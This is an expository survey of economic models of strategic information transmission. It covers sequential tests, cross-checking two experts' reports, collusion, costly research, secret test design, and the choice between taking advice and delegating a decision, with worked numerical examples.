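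The gain disappears if the expert can choose any cutoff x and test whether θ is at least x. However many periods there are, every equilibrium then conveys the same information as some equilibrium with a perfectly informed expert. An expert who can choose any cutoff can shift it slightly without giving up anything else he needs to learn, so he moves it until he is indifferent between the two neighbouring actions. The hidden yes-or-no test in the first section moved from 1/2 to 2/5 for the same reason. This is a significant limitation of the model, since testing cutoffs is a natural way to search a range.

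Stages also help when the tests concern separate aspects of a problem. Suppose an appraiser values a house at four times its location grade plus its condition grade. Each grade is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3 and takes a day to check. His bias is 1. An appraiser who already knew both grades could credibly divide the 16 possible values only into groups of 1, 3, 5 and 7, which leaves a residual variance of 2.5.

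If the buyer expects a report on the location after day 1, the expert checks the location first and reports it honestly. If he checked the condition first, he would have to guess the location grade, which matters most. After the first report, the buyer knows which of four equal groups contains the value, and the residual variance is 1.25. On day 2 the expert can also credibly say whether the condition grade is 0 or above 0, which lowers the variance to 0.5. Frug gives this case in abstract form and notes that the buyer needs both reports even though she takes no action between them.

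### When the decision-maker sets the tests

Cutoff tests can work if the decision-maker chooses the cutoffs. In Ivanov's model, she sets a decreasing series of them. The expert privately learns whether θ is above the first cutoff and reports the result, and they move to the next cutoff only if he reports that θ is below the current one. In Ivanov's example, Congress orders the military to test a weapon at successively lower temperatures, because the military is inclined to overstate the heat the weapon can withstand.

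Suppose b = 3/14 and the cutoffs are 6/7 and then 3/7. Honest reports lead to the actions 13/14, 9/14 and 3/14.

- If θ is above 6/7, the expert wants an action higher than 13/14, which is the highest on offer, so he tells the truth.
- If θ is below 6/7, he does not know how far below. Saying "above" would give him an expected loss of 1/7. Telling the truth and going on to the second test gives him 3/49, less than half as much.
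- If he then learns that θ is between 3/7 and 6/7, he would like to claim that it was above 6/7, but he has already said that it wasn't. The best action left is 9/14, which he gets by being honest.
- If θ is below 3/7, he is indifferent between the two remaining actions.

The residual variance is about 1/75, compared with 1/48 for the best set of intervals that the expert could learn and report in one step. If he learned in one step which of these three intervals contained θ, he would exaggerate whenever θ was in the middle one.

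With enough tests, the decision-maker can learn θ almost exactly if it is above 4b, and can learn which half of the range below 4b contains it otherwise. The residual variance approaches 4b³/3 as the number of tests grows. With b = 1/20, nine tests produce the same ten equal intervals as the one-step case, with a residual variance of 0.00083, and 51 tests reduce it to 0.00018. Ivanov assumes that tests are free. If every test costs the same regardless of how many cutoffs it has, one test with several cutoffs may be better value.

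The decision-maker does not have to commit to the schedule. If she changes it, the expert can stop sending useful reports, and she has no reason to risk losing them because extra information can't hurt her.

Ivanov reports that two rounds are enough for her to learn θ exactly if she can also choose the second test in response to the first report. In the uniform case, the expert could learn from the first test that θ is one of two numbers 1/2 apart, such as 0.2 and 0.7. He reports the pair, and the second test then shows him which of the two is right. If he names the wrong pair, he learns nothing from the second test. With b = 1/20, an honest expert misses his ideal by 0.05. If he lies about the pair, the best he can do is an action of 0.5, which misses his ideal by 0.25 whichever number is right, so he names the right pair. He is also honest about the second result, because claiming 0.7 when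 θ is 0.2 would push the action far above his ideal. The same protocol works for any bias up to 1/4.

However, this approach requires a great deal of control. The decision-maker has to design a test that works only for an honest expert, and the expert must have no other source of information. If the expert already knows that θ is below 1/2, for example, he learns from the first test that it is exactly 0.2. He can then name the pair 0.25 and 0.75, say that the lower number is right, and get exactly the action he wants.

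Ivanov argues that this kind of private knowledge would not affect an expert who faces falling cutoffs, which seems too strong. In the example with cutoffs at 6/7 and 3/7, an expert who already knew that θ was above 3/7 would lie after the first negative result, because he would know that θ was in the middle interval. But the effect is limited when the cutoffs are close together. With b = 1/20, an expert who knew that θ was above 1/2 would gain by lying only when θ was between 0.5 and 0.6.

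The decision-maker may not need to adjust the tests along the way. *Dynamic cheap talk with static informational control* gives a construction for the uniform case in which she chooses only the expert's first signal, in advance, and learns everything if his bias is small enough.

### An expert who gets ahead of the schedule

All these schedules fail if the expert can finish learning before his first report. Ivanov's expert would run the second test early, discover that θ was in the middle interval and claim that it was above 6/7. The doctor would run both tests on day 1 and call every illness severe. The patient would then learn only whether she was ill, as she would from a single final report.

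The loss grows gradually with the share of fast doctors. Suppose a share f of doctors can run both tests on day 1, and the patient knows f but can't tell which kind she has. Fast doctors report mild illnesses on day 1, so she spends a little less than 2 after an early report. Slow doctors still have no reason to change their plan. Her expected squared error is f/(3(1 + f)), which is about 0.03 if one doctor in ten is fast and 1/6 if all are.

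A doctor who falls behind causes a different problem. If the laboratory delays a positive result for severe illness until day 2, a patient who keeps to the original schedule will treat the doctor's report as a diagnosis of mild illness and spend 1, whatever he tells her.

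## Two experts whose reports can be compared

A schedule of tests keeps an expert honest only if he can't learn ahead of schedule. A decision-maker who can't control the timetable can ask a second expert the same question and compare the answers. Two doctors with the same laboratory results should report the same findings, so if they disagree, at least one is misreporting.

Atakan, Ekmekci and Renou (2021), in *Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk*, study two experts who choose what to learn and then advise a decision-maker, without being able to commit to honest reports. They find that when the decision-maker can compare the two reports, the experts can do as well as if they could commit. The decision-maker may gain nothing from being able to compare them.

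### The game

The game has three stages.

1. Two experts with the same preferences, who know no more than the decision-maker, each choose an experiment at the same time. Everyone sees both choices.
2. Each expert privately sees the result of his own experiment and sends the decision-maker a private message, without knowing what the other has said.
3. She reads both messages and acts.

Learning is free, and the messages are cheap talk. There are finitely many states and actions, but the payoffs can take any form. After a pair of messages that should never occur, the decision-maker may hold any belief consistent with the experiments she saw.

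The experts can also choose how closely their results are related. An experiment's result depends on the state and usually on chance, and the same chance event can affect both results. In an example from Atakan and colleagues, two statisticians who run the same test on the same sample get the same figure, but their figures can differ if each draws a separate sample. In the model, two experts who choose the same experiment always see the same result.

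The main theorem is that this game always has an equilibrium in which both experts choose the experiment they would choose if they could commit to honesty, report its result truthfully, and get their commitment payoffs.

### Two prosecutors and a judge

The prosecutor in the first section could win 60% of his cases if the law bound him to report his findings, and none if it didn't. Now suppose two prosecutors work on each case. Both want a conviction, and neither is bound to tell the truth. The judge still starts with a 0.3 probability of guilt and convicts if that probability reaches 0.5.

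1. Both prosecutors choose the investigation from the first section, which points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones. They work from one file, so they see the same result.
2. Both report the result honestly.
3. If both report guilt, the judge puts the probability of guilt at 0.5 and convicts. If both report innocence, she knows that the defendant is innocent and acquits.
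4. If they disagree, she acquits.

A prosecutor who sees a result pointing to guilt gets a conviction if he reports it and an acquittal if he denies it. If the result points to innocence, the judge will acquit whatever that prosecutor reports, because the other prosecutor is reporting innocence. So neither prosecutor gains by lying.

An expert also can't gain by choosing a different investigation, because no information could lead this judge to convict more than 60% of defendants. In general, the commitment payoff is the most an expert can get from any information when the decision-maker responds to it sensibly. The decision-maker therefore doesn't need to threaten to ignore experts who choose another experiment.

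Honest prosecutors never disagree, so Bayes' rule doesn't determine what the judge should believe after a disagreement. She acquits if she puts the probability of guilt below 0.5. That belief is reasonable because the only false report a prosecutor could hope to gain from is one of guilt, so the report of innocence is more credible.

The conviction rate rises from zero with one prosecutor to 60% with two. But the judge is still right only 70% of the time, the same as if she ignored the prosecutors and acquitted everybody, so only the prosecutors gain.

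### Why a suitable punishment always exists

When two reports conflict, the decision-maker knows that somebody lied but not who. Her response must therefore deter a liar whatever the true result was, and it must be her best action under some belief. In the prosecutors' case, acquittal meets both requirements. Atakan and colleagues call such a response a uniform punishment. Their main technical contribution is to prove that one always exists for the experiment the experts like best.

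A short argument covers experiments with two results. On a graph of an expert's payoff against the decision-maker's belief, a straight line joins his honest payoffs at the two beliefs the experiment can produce. Between these beliefs, his value function never rises above the line, since otherwise the experiment would not be the best under commitment. His payoff from the action she would choose at any belief in between, if that action is held fixed, also follows a straight line as the belief changes. This second line is on or below the first at that belief, so it must be on or below it at at least one end. Every action she might choose therefore deters at least one of the two possible liars.

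If some action deters both, she can use it. Otherwise, the actions she chooses near each belief deter only an expert who holds that belief. At some belief between the two, she switches from one kind of action to the other and is indifferent between them. She can then mix them in proportions that make the expert's payoff line parallel to the honest line. Because the mixture's line is on or below the honest line at the switching point, it is on or below it everywhere, so the mixture deters both.

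Atakan and colleagues illustrate this with a decision-maker who has four actions and puts the probability of one of two states at 0.45. One of her two middle actions is best for her when that probability is between 0.3 and 0.4, and the other when it is between 0.4 and 0.6. The experts' best experiment moves her belief to 0.3 or 0.6. Suppose, using invented payoffs, that an honest expert gets 2 after either result.

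| Her response | Expert's payoff if the result was 0.3 | Expert's payoff if the result was 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| What honest reports lead to | 2 | 2 |
| Lower middle action | 0 | 3 |
| Higher middle action | 3 | 0 |
| Half of each | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Neither middle action alone deters lying after both results, but the mixture does. The mixture is her best response only if she puts the probability at exactly 0.4, which is a demanding requirement for a real decision-maker. For experiments with more than two results, the proof uses linear-programming duality and a fixed-point theorem.

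The guarantee doesn't hold for every experiment. If the experts in this example learned the state exactly, comparing their reports would not make them report truthfully, because in each state the decision-maker's best action is the worst one for the experts.

According to Atakan and colleagues, Elliot Lipnowski showed that an expert can reach his commitment payoff without a colleague if his value function has no jumps. They consider this a strong condition. With two states and two actions, it means that the expert must be indifferent whenever the decision-maker is. The prosecutor doesn't meet it, because his payoff jumps from 0 to 1 at the belief where the judge is indifferent.

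### Who gains from the comparison

The contractor example from an earlier section shows how much difference a second expert can make. The contractor earns 2 if the mayor cancels or launches the programme, 1 more if that decision turns out to be a mistake, and nothing if the mayor runs a pilot. When he was the only expert, no study could make his advice credible, so the mayor, who thought success and failure equally likely, always ran a pilot.

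Two contractors can share a study that moves her belief to 1/3 or 2/3. If their reports agree, she cancels after the bad result and launches after the good one. If they disagree, she runs a pilot. A pilot is best for her at every belief between 1/3 and 2/3, so this response doesn't depend on which report she believes. A contractor who lies while the other is honest gets 0 instead of 2.33, so both report honestly, and each earns his full commitment payoff.

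The mayor gains nothing from this study, because a pilot would be just as good for her after either result. But the two contractors could also be honest about a study that reveals the truth. They would then earn 2 each, still well above the 0 they get if their reports conflict, and the mayor's average payoff would rise from 0.5 to 1.5. Two prosecutors could likewise choose an investigation that reveals everything, and the judge would then always be right and convict only the guilty 30%.

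Atakan and colleagues show that if the experts gain from persuasion under commitment and none of the decision-maker's actions is redundant, then at almost all priors there is an equilibrium in which she strictly gains too. They prove this by adjusting the experts' favourite study so that she learns something useful from it.

The mayor may not get this equilibrium, because the contractors prefer the vaguer study. To hold them to the revealing one, she has to threaten to ignore them both if either openly chooses something else. This threat has the same weakness as the threat to ignore an expert who has done too little work. Under Lyu and Suen's convention that the players reach the equilibrium the experts like best, the mayor and the judge gain nothing.

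A second expert can make the decision-maker worse off. When the mayor put the chance of success at 0.2, the evaluator who earns his living from pilots had to choose a fairly revealing study to be credible on his own. Two evaluators can both report the vaguer study that he would have chosen under commitment, if the mayor cancels whenever they disagree. Their payoff rises from 0.4 to 1.4, and the mayor's falls from 0.3 to 0.

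Atakan and colleagues show that if the experts would gain nothing from persuasion at any prior, the decision-maker learns nothing useful in any equilibrium, even by comparing their reports, again leaving aside redundant actions. The clearest case is when the experts' payoffs are exactly the opposite of hers. The action she would take after an honest report is already the worst one for them, so she cannot punish them for lying, and they gain from any lie that changes her action.

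### Who has to see what

The theorem assumes that everyone sees which experiments the experts chose, but Atakan and colleagues show that less is enough.

- If the experts see each other's choices and the decision-maker doesn't, they can agree on an alarm message that they never otherwise use. If either expert chooses a different experiment, both send the alarm, and she responds with the punishment.
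- If she sees the choices and the experts don't see each other's, she simply follows the report of the one who chose the expected experiment. The other gains nothing by his change.

Comparing reports can also deter secret extra learning, which ruled out many of the single-expert equilibria. A founder advising alone would pay up to 1/3 for a second look after his study proved inconclusive. If two founders share the study and the mayor runs a pilot whenever their reports disagree, a second look is worth nothing to either of them. A founder who secretly learned that the programme works could claim that the study detected success, but the other would report an inconclusive result, and the mayor would run the pilot she would have run anyway.

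### Lying together

In all these checks, one expert lies while the other tells the truth. Two contractors who have seen the bad result each expect 2.33 from a cancellation, but if both reported the good result, the mayor would launch and each would expect 2.67. If they can talk before reporting, both gain by agreeing to lie. The mayor would foresee this and trust them no more than she trusted one contractor. Two prosecutors would likewise agree to report guilt in every case.

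Collusion is the most serious objection to the theorem, because the conditions that make honesty possible also make collusion easy. One punishment deters both experts because their interests coincide. They also have to choose the same study and work from the same sample, and two experts who can coordinate on that could probably coordinate on their reports too.

A decision-maker who worries about collusion can try to keep the experts apart, but they don't have to report at the same time. In the April 2021 version of their paper, Atakan and colleagues let her consult one expert first and then tell the other whatever she likes before he reports. In equilibrium the second expert ignores what she tells him, so he learns nothing about the first report and is as honest as before.

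If the second expert hears the first report before giving his own, the equilibrium breaks down. Suppose the study gave the bad result and the first contractor announces the good one. The second can confirm the lie and expect a payoff of 2.67, or contradict it and get a pilot, which is worth nothing to him. He will confirm it, and the first contractor, expecting this, lies. Atakan and colleagues cite similar findings by Vijay Krishna and John Morgan. In their models, two perfectly informed experts can reveal everything if they speak at the same time but not if one speaks after the other.

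The survey *Learning from Experts* (2008) describes a compromise in which the decision-maker sorts several experts into groups. Members of a group can talk to each other, but each group only sends her a report. She learns more this way than the experts would like to reveal.

Consulting experts one at a time causes a further problem if each consultation costs something and she can stop whenever she likes. In a model by Thordal-Le Quement, each expert is either unbiased or wants the highest possible action, and she can't tell which. A biased expert doesn't want his advice checked, so he imitates an unbiased one to discourage her from asking anyone else. As a result, she can be worse off when more experts are available, when they are more trustworthy or when consulting them costs less.

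### When the two results can differ

Real experts rarely see exactly the same thing, and even a small difference between the two prosecutors' results stops them from reporting truthfully. Suppose that in one of every hundred cases where the first prosecutor's result points to innocence, the second's mistakenly points to guilt. If the first reports innocence, the judge will acquit. If he reports guilt, he has a 1% chance of a conviction and loses nothing, because a disagreement also leads to an acquittal. So he always reports guilt. If the first prosecutor's result can also be mistaken in this way, the second has the same incentive, and the judge again ignores both reports.

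The contractors have much more room for error, because a disagreement leaves them worse off. Suppose each runs the study on his own sample. The study is right two thirds of the time, so a contractor with a bad result puts the chance of success at 1/3. He puts the chance that the other contractor also has a bad result at 5/9, which is above one half because both samples depend on whether the programme really works. If he is honest, the mayor cancels when the other result is also bad and otherwise runs a pilot, and he gets 11/9 on average. If he claims a good result, she launches when the other result is good and otherwise runs a pilot, and he gets 10/9 on average, so he does slightly better by being honest.

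The mayor's belief is 1/5 after two bad results, 4/5 after two good ones, and 1/2 after a split. A pilot is the right decision at 1/2, so she runs one when the experts disagree. They now disagree 44% of the time even though neither lies. The table compares the arrangements.

| Arrangement | Each contractor's average payoff | Mayor's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| One contractor | 0 | 0.50 |
| Two, with one shared sample | 2.33 | 0.50 |
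| Two, with separate samples | 1.22 | 0.72 |
| Two, both learning the truth | 2.00 | 1.50 |

The contractors would rather share a sample, but the mayor would rather they used separate ones, because she learns something new from a second sample. Atakan and colleagues point to this tension in the design of committees. A decision-maker can learn more from experts with different specialisms, and in a model by Marco Battaglini she can learn everything by consulting each expert about a different dimension of the problem. But she can compare reports only where the experts' knowledge overlaps, and the experts prefer it to overlap.

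Battaggion and Karakoç (2022), in *On the bright side of correlation information transmission*, study two partly informed experts whose biases the decision-maker doesn't know. They find that correlation between the experts' information makes the conditions for truth-telling stricter, but that high correlation may discipline a strongly biased expert.

### Experts with different biases

The two experts need not have identical preferences. Atakan and colleagues show that the equilibrium still holds if the second expert's payoff is a weighted average of the first expert's and the decision-maker's. The punishment is designed to deter the first expert, and the decision-maker would never prefer it to the right action for the true result, so an expert whose payoff is a weighted average of theirs doesn't prefer it either.

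With squared losses, the theorem covers two experts whose biases have the same direction but different sizes. An expert who could commit would learn θ exactly and reveal it, so by the theorem two such experts can do the same without commitment, however large their biases are. In the uniform case, the decision-maker can achieve this by acting on the lower of the two reports. An expert who exaggerates changes nothing, because the other's honest report is lower, and one who understates moves the action further below what he wants. A single expert with a bias of 0.3 can only babble, whereas with two such experts there is no residual variance.

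This rule has the same weakness as the two prosecutors. If each expert sees θ with a small error, an expert who exaggerates raises the action whenever his own reading is the lower one, and otherwise does himself little harm. More elaborate equilibria can work despite these errors. Atakan and colleagues cite a result by Attila Ambrus and Shih En Lu that experts who observe the state imperfectly can come arbitrarily close to revealing it if the range of states is large enough.

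Experts with opposite biases are harder to punish, because what hurts one may help the other. Suppose a prosecutor and a defence lawyer see the same result and neither can prove it. The prosecutor wants to raise the chance of conviction and the defence lawyer wants to lower it, whatever rule the judge uses to turn their statements into a verdict. Neither cares about the truth, so they face the same contest whether the result points to guilt or innocence. In equilibrium, the chance of conviction is therefore the same after either result, and the judge does no better than she would without them.

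Opposed experts who do care about the state can be more useful. *Learning from Experts* reports that a decision-maker always gains something from consulting two experts whose biases run in opposite directions. But if she wants them to reveal everything, she may have to respond to small disagreements with an action that fits neither report. Suppose one expert wants an action 0.05 above θ and the other an action 0.05 below it, and they report 0.52 and 0.50. Any action between the reports would reward whichever expert had lied, so to deter both she has to choose 0.42 or less, or 0.60 or more. Atakan and colleagues also prove a stricter version of their theorem for experts with the same preferences, in which the decision-maker always believes one of the two conflicting reports.

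### When learning is costly

When two experts acquire the same study, each bears its full cost, but the second copy adds no information. Suppose each prosecutor values a conviction at 1 and investigating has a cost. If the judge can see who has investigated, each prosecutor will bear a cost of up to 0.6, because if he didn't investigate, the judge would have only one informed prosecutor and would convict nobody.

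If the judge can't see whether the prosecutors investigate, the arrangement fails however little effort investigating takes. A prosecutor who skips the investigation and always reports guilt still wins 60% of his cases, because the other prosecutor's report decides the verdict. Each would therefore rather leave the work to the other, and if neither investigates, the judge learns nothing from their reports.

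The contractors are less able to rely on each other. A contractor who skips the shared study and always reports the bad result matches his colleague only half the time and gets a pilot otherwise. His average payoff falls from 2.33 to 1.17, so he will pay up to 1.17 for the study even though the mayor can't see whether he runs it.

The judge could put prosecutors in a similar position by asking for a detail that only the investigation reveals. Suppose a file that points to guilt also contains one of ten exhibit numbers, which are unrelated to the defendant's guilt. She convicts only if both prosecutors report guilt and give the same number. A prosecutor who hasn't opened the file guesses correctly one time in ten, so his conviction rate falls to 6%, and the investigation is worth 0.54 to him. This works only if he has no easier way to get the number, such as asking his colleague.

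Free-riding also affects experts who can prove what they find. *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2017) studies experts who invest in evidence that they can hide but not falsify, so their reports are not cheap talk. Each expert wants to move the decision-maker's belief in his own direction and shows her only the evidence that helps him. When more experts are available, each invests less in evidence. The decision-maker can be worse off as a result, even if the added expert's interests are opposed to the first expert's.

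An expert gains from learning only when he finds something worth showing. If he finds nothing worth showing, he has to keep silent, and the decision-maker takes his silence as a bad sign. When there are other experts, their reports will on average move her belief back towards the truth, so silence hurts him less than it would if he were the only expert.

Suppose a drug is equally likely to work or fail, and its sponsor wants a regulator to think it works. He can pay 0.24p to find conclusive proof that it works or that it fails with probability p, where p is at most 0.8. His payoff is the probability the regulator assigns to the drug working. On his own, he chooses p = 0.8. The regulator then sees proof for 80% of the drugs that work, assigns a probability of 1/6 to the drug working if he shows her nothing, and has an expected squared error of 0.083.

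If two sponsors behave alike, each searches with a probability of only 0.25. The regulator then sees proof for 44% of the drugs that work, and her expected squared error rises to 0.18. (There is also an equilibrium in which only one of them searches, and she is as well informed as with one sponsor.) If the second sponsor is instead a rival who wants her to think that the drug fails, and who searches as hard as the first, she puts the chance that the drug works at 1/2 instead of 1/6 when both are silent, because she is suspicious of both. Proof that the drug works is therefore worth less to the sponsor than when he was alone.

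Onuchic describes the finding as each expert free-riding on what the others learn. Extra experts can also do harm when the experts already have evidence, as Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) show in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*. If showing evidence is costly, adding experts makes each one less willing to show it, and the decision-maker may end up worse off. If hiding it is costly instead, each becomes more willing to show it.

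### Checking one expert with a secret test

A decision-maker who controls what the expert learns can make a similar comparison with only one expert. In Krähmer's *Information Design and Strategic Communication* (2021), the decision-maker chooses the expert's experiment at random and keeps the choice secret from him. Since only she knows which experiment he ran, she can check whether his report is consistent with it. Krähmer shows that this lets the decision-maker do almost as well as if she knew the state herself, even when their interests conflict strongly.

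Suppose the judge has a list of 100 words and secretly picks one at random to mean "guilty" and another to mean "innocent". A laboratory finds out whether the defendant is guilty and gives the prosecutor the matching word. He then reports a word to the judge, who convicts only if it is the word for "guilty". Since the prosecutor doesn't know what his word means, he expects a conviction 30% of the time if he reports it. Any other word almost certainly has no meaning, so reporting one gives him less than a 1% chance of a conviction. He therefore reports the word he was given, and the judge always reaches the correct verdict.

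Ivanov and Sam's *Cheap talk with private signal structures* shows that, with squared losses, a decision-maker who randomizes between two perfectly informative experiments can learn everything from an expert with any bias. In the uniform case, she could give the expert a gauge that shows either θ or 1 − θ, with equal probability, and not tell him which. He reports the reading, and she converts it back into θ. If he adds d to the reading, he raises her action by d on a normal gauge and lowers it by d on a reversed one. With a bias of b, his expected loss then rises from b² to b² + d², so he reports the reading exactly.

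The gauge works only if the expert cannot otherwise tell whether it is reversed. If he already knows that θ is above 1/2, he can infer from a reading of 0.2 that the gauge is reversed and θ is 0.8. He can then report 0.15 to get an action of 0.85. The code words are less vulnerable to such prior knowledge. A prosecutor who already knows that the defendant is innocent knows what his own word means, but he still has to guess the word for "guilty", with one chance in 99 of being right.

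## Taking advice, delegating the decision, or learning for oneself

In every arrangement so far, the decision-maker has kept the decision and tried to get an honest report from an expert whose goals differ from hers. She could instead let the expert choose the action, which economists call delegation, or do the research herself without consulting him.

### Handing the decision to an expert who already knows

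*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) compares advice with delegation when the expert is better informed than the decision-maker. An expert who can act on what he knows has no reason to distort it. If he knows θ, he takes the action θ + b, so the decision-maker's loss is b² in every state. If she acts on his advice instead, her action is right on average but imprecise. Dessein found that she prefers to delegate unless the conflict of interest is too large relative to her uncertainty.

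Foerster and Habermacher (2025) point out in *Authority, Communication, and Internal Markets* that delegation beats informative advice at every bias in the uniform case with squared losses. Jain and Roy's formula from the first section shows why. Advice with j messages leaves a residual variance of 1/(12j²) + (j² − 1)b²/3, and with two or more messages the last term alone is at least b², the expected loss from delegation. When the bias is 1/4 or more, advice conveys nothing, but delegation still beats an uninformed decision until b reaches 0.289, the standard deviation of θ.

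When the expert's bias b is 1/20, the decision maker loses 1/400 if she delegates and 43/2700, more than six times as much, if she relies on advice. Delegation also cuts the expert's loss from 0.018 to zero.

Delegation has to be binding, though. If the expert chooses 0.55, the decision-maker can infer that θ is 0.5 and would want to change the action to 0.5. If he expected her to do that, his choice would be only a message, as in cheap talk. Dessein found that keeping a right of veto typically makes the decision-maker worse off unless the conflict is extreme. Foerster and Habermacher, who have in mind a multinational's headquarters and its subsidiaries, assume that headquarters can commit to delegating. But they also quote a remark that headquarters can always take back control of a subsidiary's tangible assets, which makes that commitment harder to rely on.

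### Caps, intermediaries and payments

The decision-maker can improve on full delegation by ruling out some actions. In the uniform case, the best rule lets the expert choose anything up to 1 − b. He hits this cap whenever θ is above 1 − 2b, and the average state in that range is 1 − b, so the capped action is right on average. Her loss is then b² − 4b³/3. With b = 1/20, the cap lowers her loss only from 0.0025 to 0.0023. With b = 0.3, she would lose 0.090 by delegating fully and 0.083 by deciding without him, but only 0.054 with the cap. A cap makes delegation worthwhile at any bias below 1/2, while advice is informative only at biases below 1/4.

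Dessein also identified cases in which the decision-maker should delegate to an intermediary. Suppose the expert's bias is 1/4, so delegating fully to the expert gives her a loss of 0.0625. She could instead hand the decision to a manager with a bias of 0.18, who takes advice from the expert. The manager and the expert disagree by only 0.07, so three messages are possible and the residual variance is 0.022. Adding 0.18² for the manager's own bias gives a loss of 0.055. In the uniform case, an intermediary can help only if the expert's bias is above 1/6, because below that the imprecision of the advice adds more to her loss than the smaller bias removes.

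In Foerster and Habermacher's model, the expert sets one price for advising the decision maker and another for making the decision himself. He makes these offers before he knows θ, and he learns θ, at no cost, only if she accepts one of them. The price of deciding can be negative, meaning he pays her for the right to decide. Foerster and Habermacher show that the players always reach an arrangement that maximizes their combined payoff.

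Suppose the expert's bias b is 0.4 and a given loss is worth the same amount of money to him and to the decision maker. If she decides without information, she loses 0.083 and he loses 0.243. If he decides, she loses 0.160 and he loses nothing. He can pay her 0.077 to cover the difference and still be better off by 0.167. If a given loss is worth less than about a third as much money to him as to her, he will not pay enough, and she decides without information.

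An expert who sells his services in this way will also offer to cap his own choices. A cap that benefits the decision-maker raises the price she will pay, so he considers her interests when he designs it. In the uniform case, such offers eliminate cheap-talk advice.

### Advice from an expert who knows less

All these results assume the expert knows θ exactly. In Ivanov's 2010 model, the decision-maker can limit what the expert learns, and this reverses the ranking. The table compares the arrangements at b = 1/20.

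| Arrangement | Her loss |
|---|---|
| She decides without information | 0.0833 |
| Advice from an expert who knows θ | 0.0159 |
| Decision handed to an expert who knows which of ten intervals contains θ | 0.0033 |
| Decision handed to an expert who knows θ | 0.0025 |
| The same, with a cap at 0.95 | 0.0023 |
| Advice from an expert who knows which of ten intervals contains θ | 0.0008 |

The expert limited to ten intervals reports honestly, so his advice conveys everything he learns, and letting him decide would only add b² to the decision maker's loss. More generally, if she lets the expert learn the largest number of equal intervals that he will report honestly, his advice beats delegation to a fully informed expert whenever b is 1/4 or less. When the bias is small, her loss is about b²/3 with advice and b² with delegation.

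Delegation, however, requires much less control over what the expert learns. If the expert with ten intervals secretly learns θ, the decision-maker's loss rises to 0.0031 while she still trusts him, slightly more than under delegation, and to 0.0159 once she adjusts. Delegation is also less sensitive to a mistake about the bias. If b is 0.051 instead of 0.05, her loss is 0.0026 under delegation but 0.0083 under the ten-interval scheme, as an earlier section showed. Delegation also has only one equilibrium, while advice always has a babbling equilibrium. A decision-maker who can't control what her expert learns is therefore safer delegating the decision.

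### When somebody has to pay for the research

If learning is costly, the decision-maker also has to consider who will do it. Argenziano and colleagues compare the three arrangements when the expert and the decision-maker can buy the same trials at the same price, c. If she learns alone, she buys n* trials, bears their cost and takes the right action given the results. If she delegates both the research and the decision, the expert buys the same n* trials, because he loses as much from imprecision as she does. Delegation therefore leaves the decision equally precise, but it saves her c·n* and adds a loss of b².

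If the expert runs n* trials and reports them all, his advice lets her take an unbiased action without paying for research. Argenziano and colleagues show in a corollary that she strictly prefers any Pareto-efficient advice equilibrium to either delegating the decision or learning for herself if b is within the limits given earlier for the expert's favourite equilibrium. At a price of 1/100, these limits are 0.108 when she can see how many trials he runs and 0.054 when she can't.

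The next table goes beyond those limits. It assumes that she can see the number of trials and that the players reach the expert's preferred equilibrium, which is the worst for her among the efficient equilibria.

| Price of a trial | Bias | Loss if she learns alone | Loss if she delegates | Loss with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 0.05 | 0.062 | 0.044 | 0.042 |
| 1/100 | 0.15 | 0.062 | 0.064 | 0.056 |
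| 1/100 | 0.25 | 0.062 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 1/10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0080 | 0.0042 | 0.0041 |
| 1/10,000 | 0.05 | 0.0080 | 0.0066 | 0.0167 |
| 1/10,000 | 0.10 | 0.0080 | 0.0141 | 0.0300 |

At a price of 1/100, delegation is never the best arrangement, whatever the bias. The decision maker should take advice if the bias is moderate and do the research herself if it is large. The expert runs so few trials that his possible findings are far apart, so he can report them honestly and she loses no information by taking advice instead of delegating. At a price of 1/10,000, an expert with a bias of 0.05 could learn a lot but credibly report only a little of it, so delegation is best, as in Dessein's model. Advice beats delegation when research is expensive enough to keep the expert's knowledge coarse, or when the bias is tiny.

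The table leaves out the extra effort she can sometimes get from an adviser. Argenziano and colleagues found gains of 40% to 52% over learning alone when the adviser runs one extra trial. Advice gains less over delegation, which already saves her the cost of research. With a price of 1/100 and a bias of 0.05, an adviser who runs three trials leaves her with a loss of 0.033, which is 46% lower than if she learned alone and 25% lower than under delegation. If she can hold him to six trials by threatening to ignore him, her loss is 0.021, half her loss under delegation.

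For the two players together, delegation is no better than her learning alone. In both cases one person runs n* trials and takes the action he or she likes best, which differs from the other's preferred action by the size of the bias. The pair can do better if he does the research and she decides, as an earlier section showed. Argenziano and colleagues note that some law firms divide the work this way, citing a 1988 study by Nelson which found that some lawyers in a firm mostly gather information while others plan strategy and argue motions. This fits the model, but firms have other reasons to specialize, and Argenziano and colleagues acknowledge that in large firms the division may just reflect the difference between partners and associates.

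### An expert who chooses whose interests to study

In the models above, learning more about θ tells the expert more about both players' ideal actions, because the two ideals always differ by b. In *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, Deimen and Szalay (2019) instead treat the decision-maker's ideal action, ω, and the expert's, η, as separate unknowns with mean zero, equal variance, and a correlation ρ between 0 and 1. For example, a consultant may care more about a plan's results this year, and the firm he advises more about its results over ten years. Without new information, both players would keep the status quo, an action of zero, so they disagree only about how to respond to new information.

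The game runs as follows:

1. The decision-maker, who has no time to learn anything herself, chooses between advice and delegation.
2. The expert chooses how precise a signal to get about ω and how precise a signal to get about η. Precision is free, and she sees his choice.
3. He sees the signals in private.
4. He either reports to her or takes the action, depending on what she chose.

Under delegation, the expert learns η exactly and chooses his own ideal action. If his ideal action and the decision-maker's each have variance 1 and their correlation is ρ, her expected loss is 2(1 − ρ). When ρ is below 1/2, this loss exceeds 1, which is her loss from keeping the status quo, so she would do better not to delegate.

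Advice is more complicated. Let x be the expert's best estimate of his own ideal action after he has seen both signals. If two sets of findings give him the same x, he has the same preferences over the decision-maker's actions in both cases, so his message can give her information only about x. Her best response to x is rx, where r is the covariance of ω and x divided by the variance of x.

If the expert studies only his own ideal action, then x = η and r = ρ. Suppose ρ = 1/2 and he finds that his ideal action is 10. He wants the decision maker to choose 10, but if she believed him she would choose 5. He would therefore exaggerate, so she can learn only which interval x lies in. Because his bias is (1 − r)x, they disagree more the further x is from the status quo.

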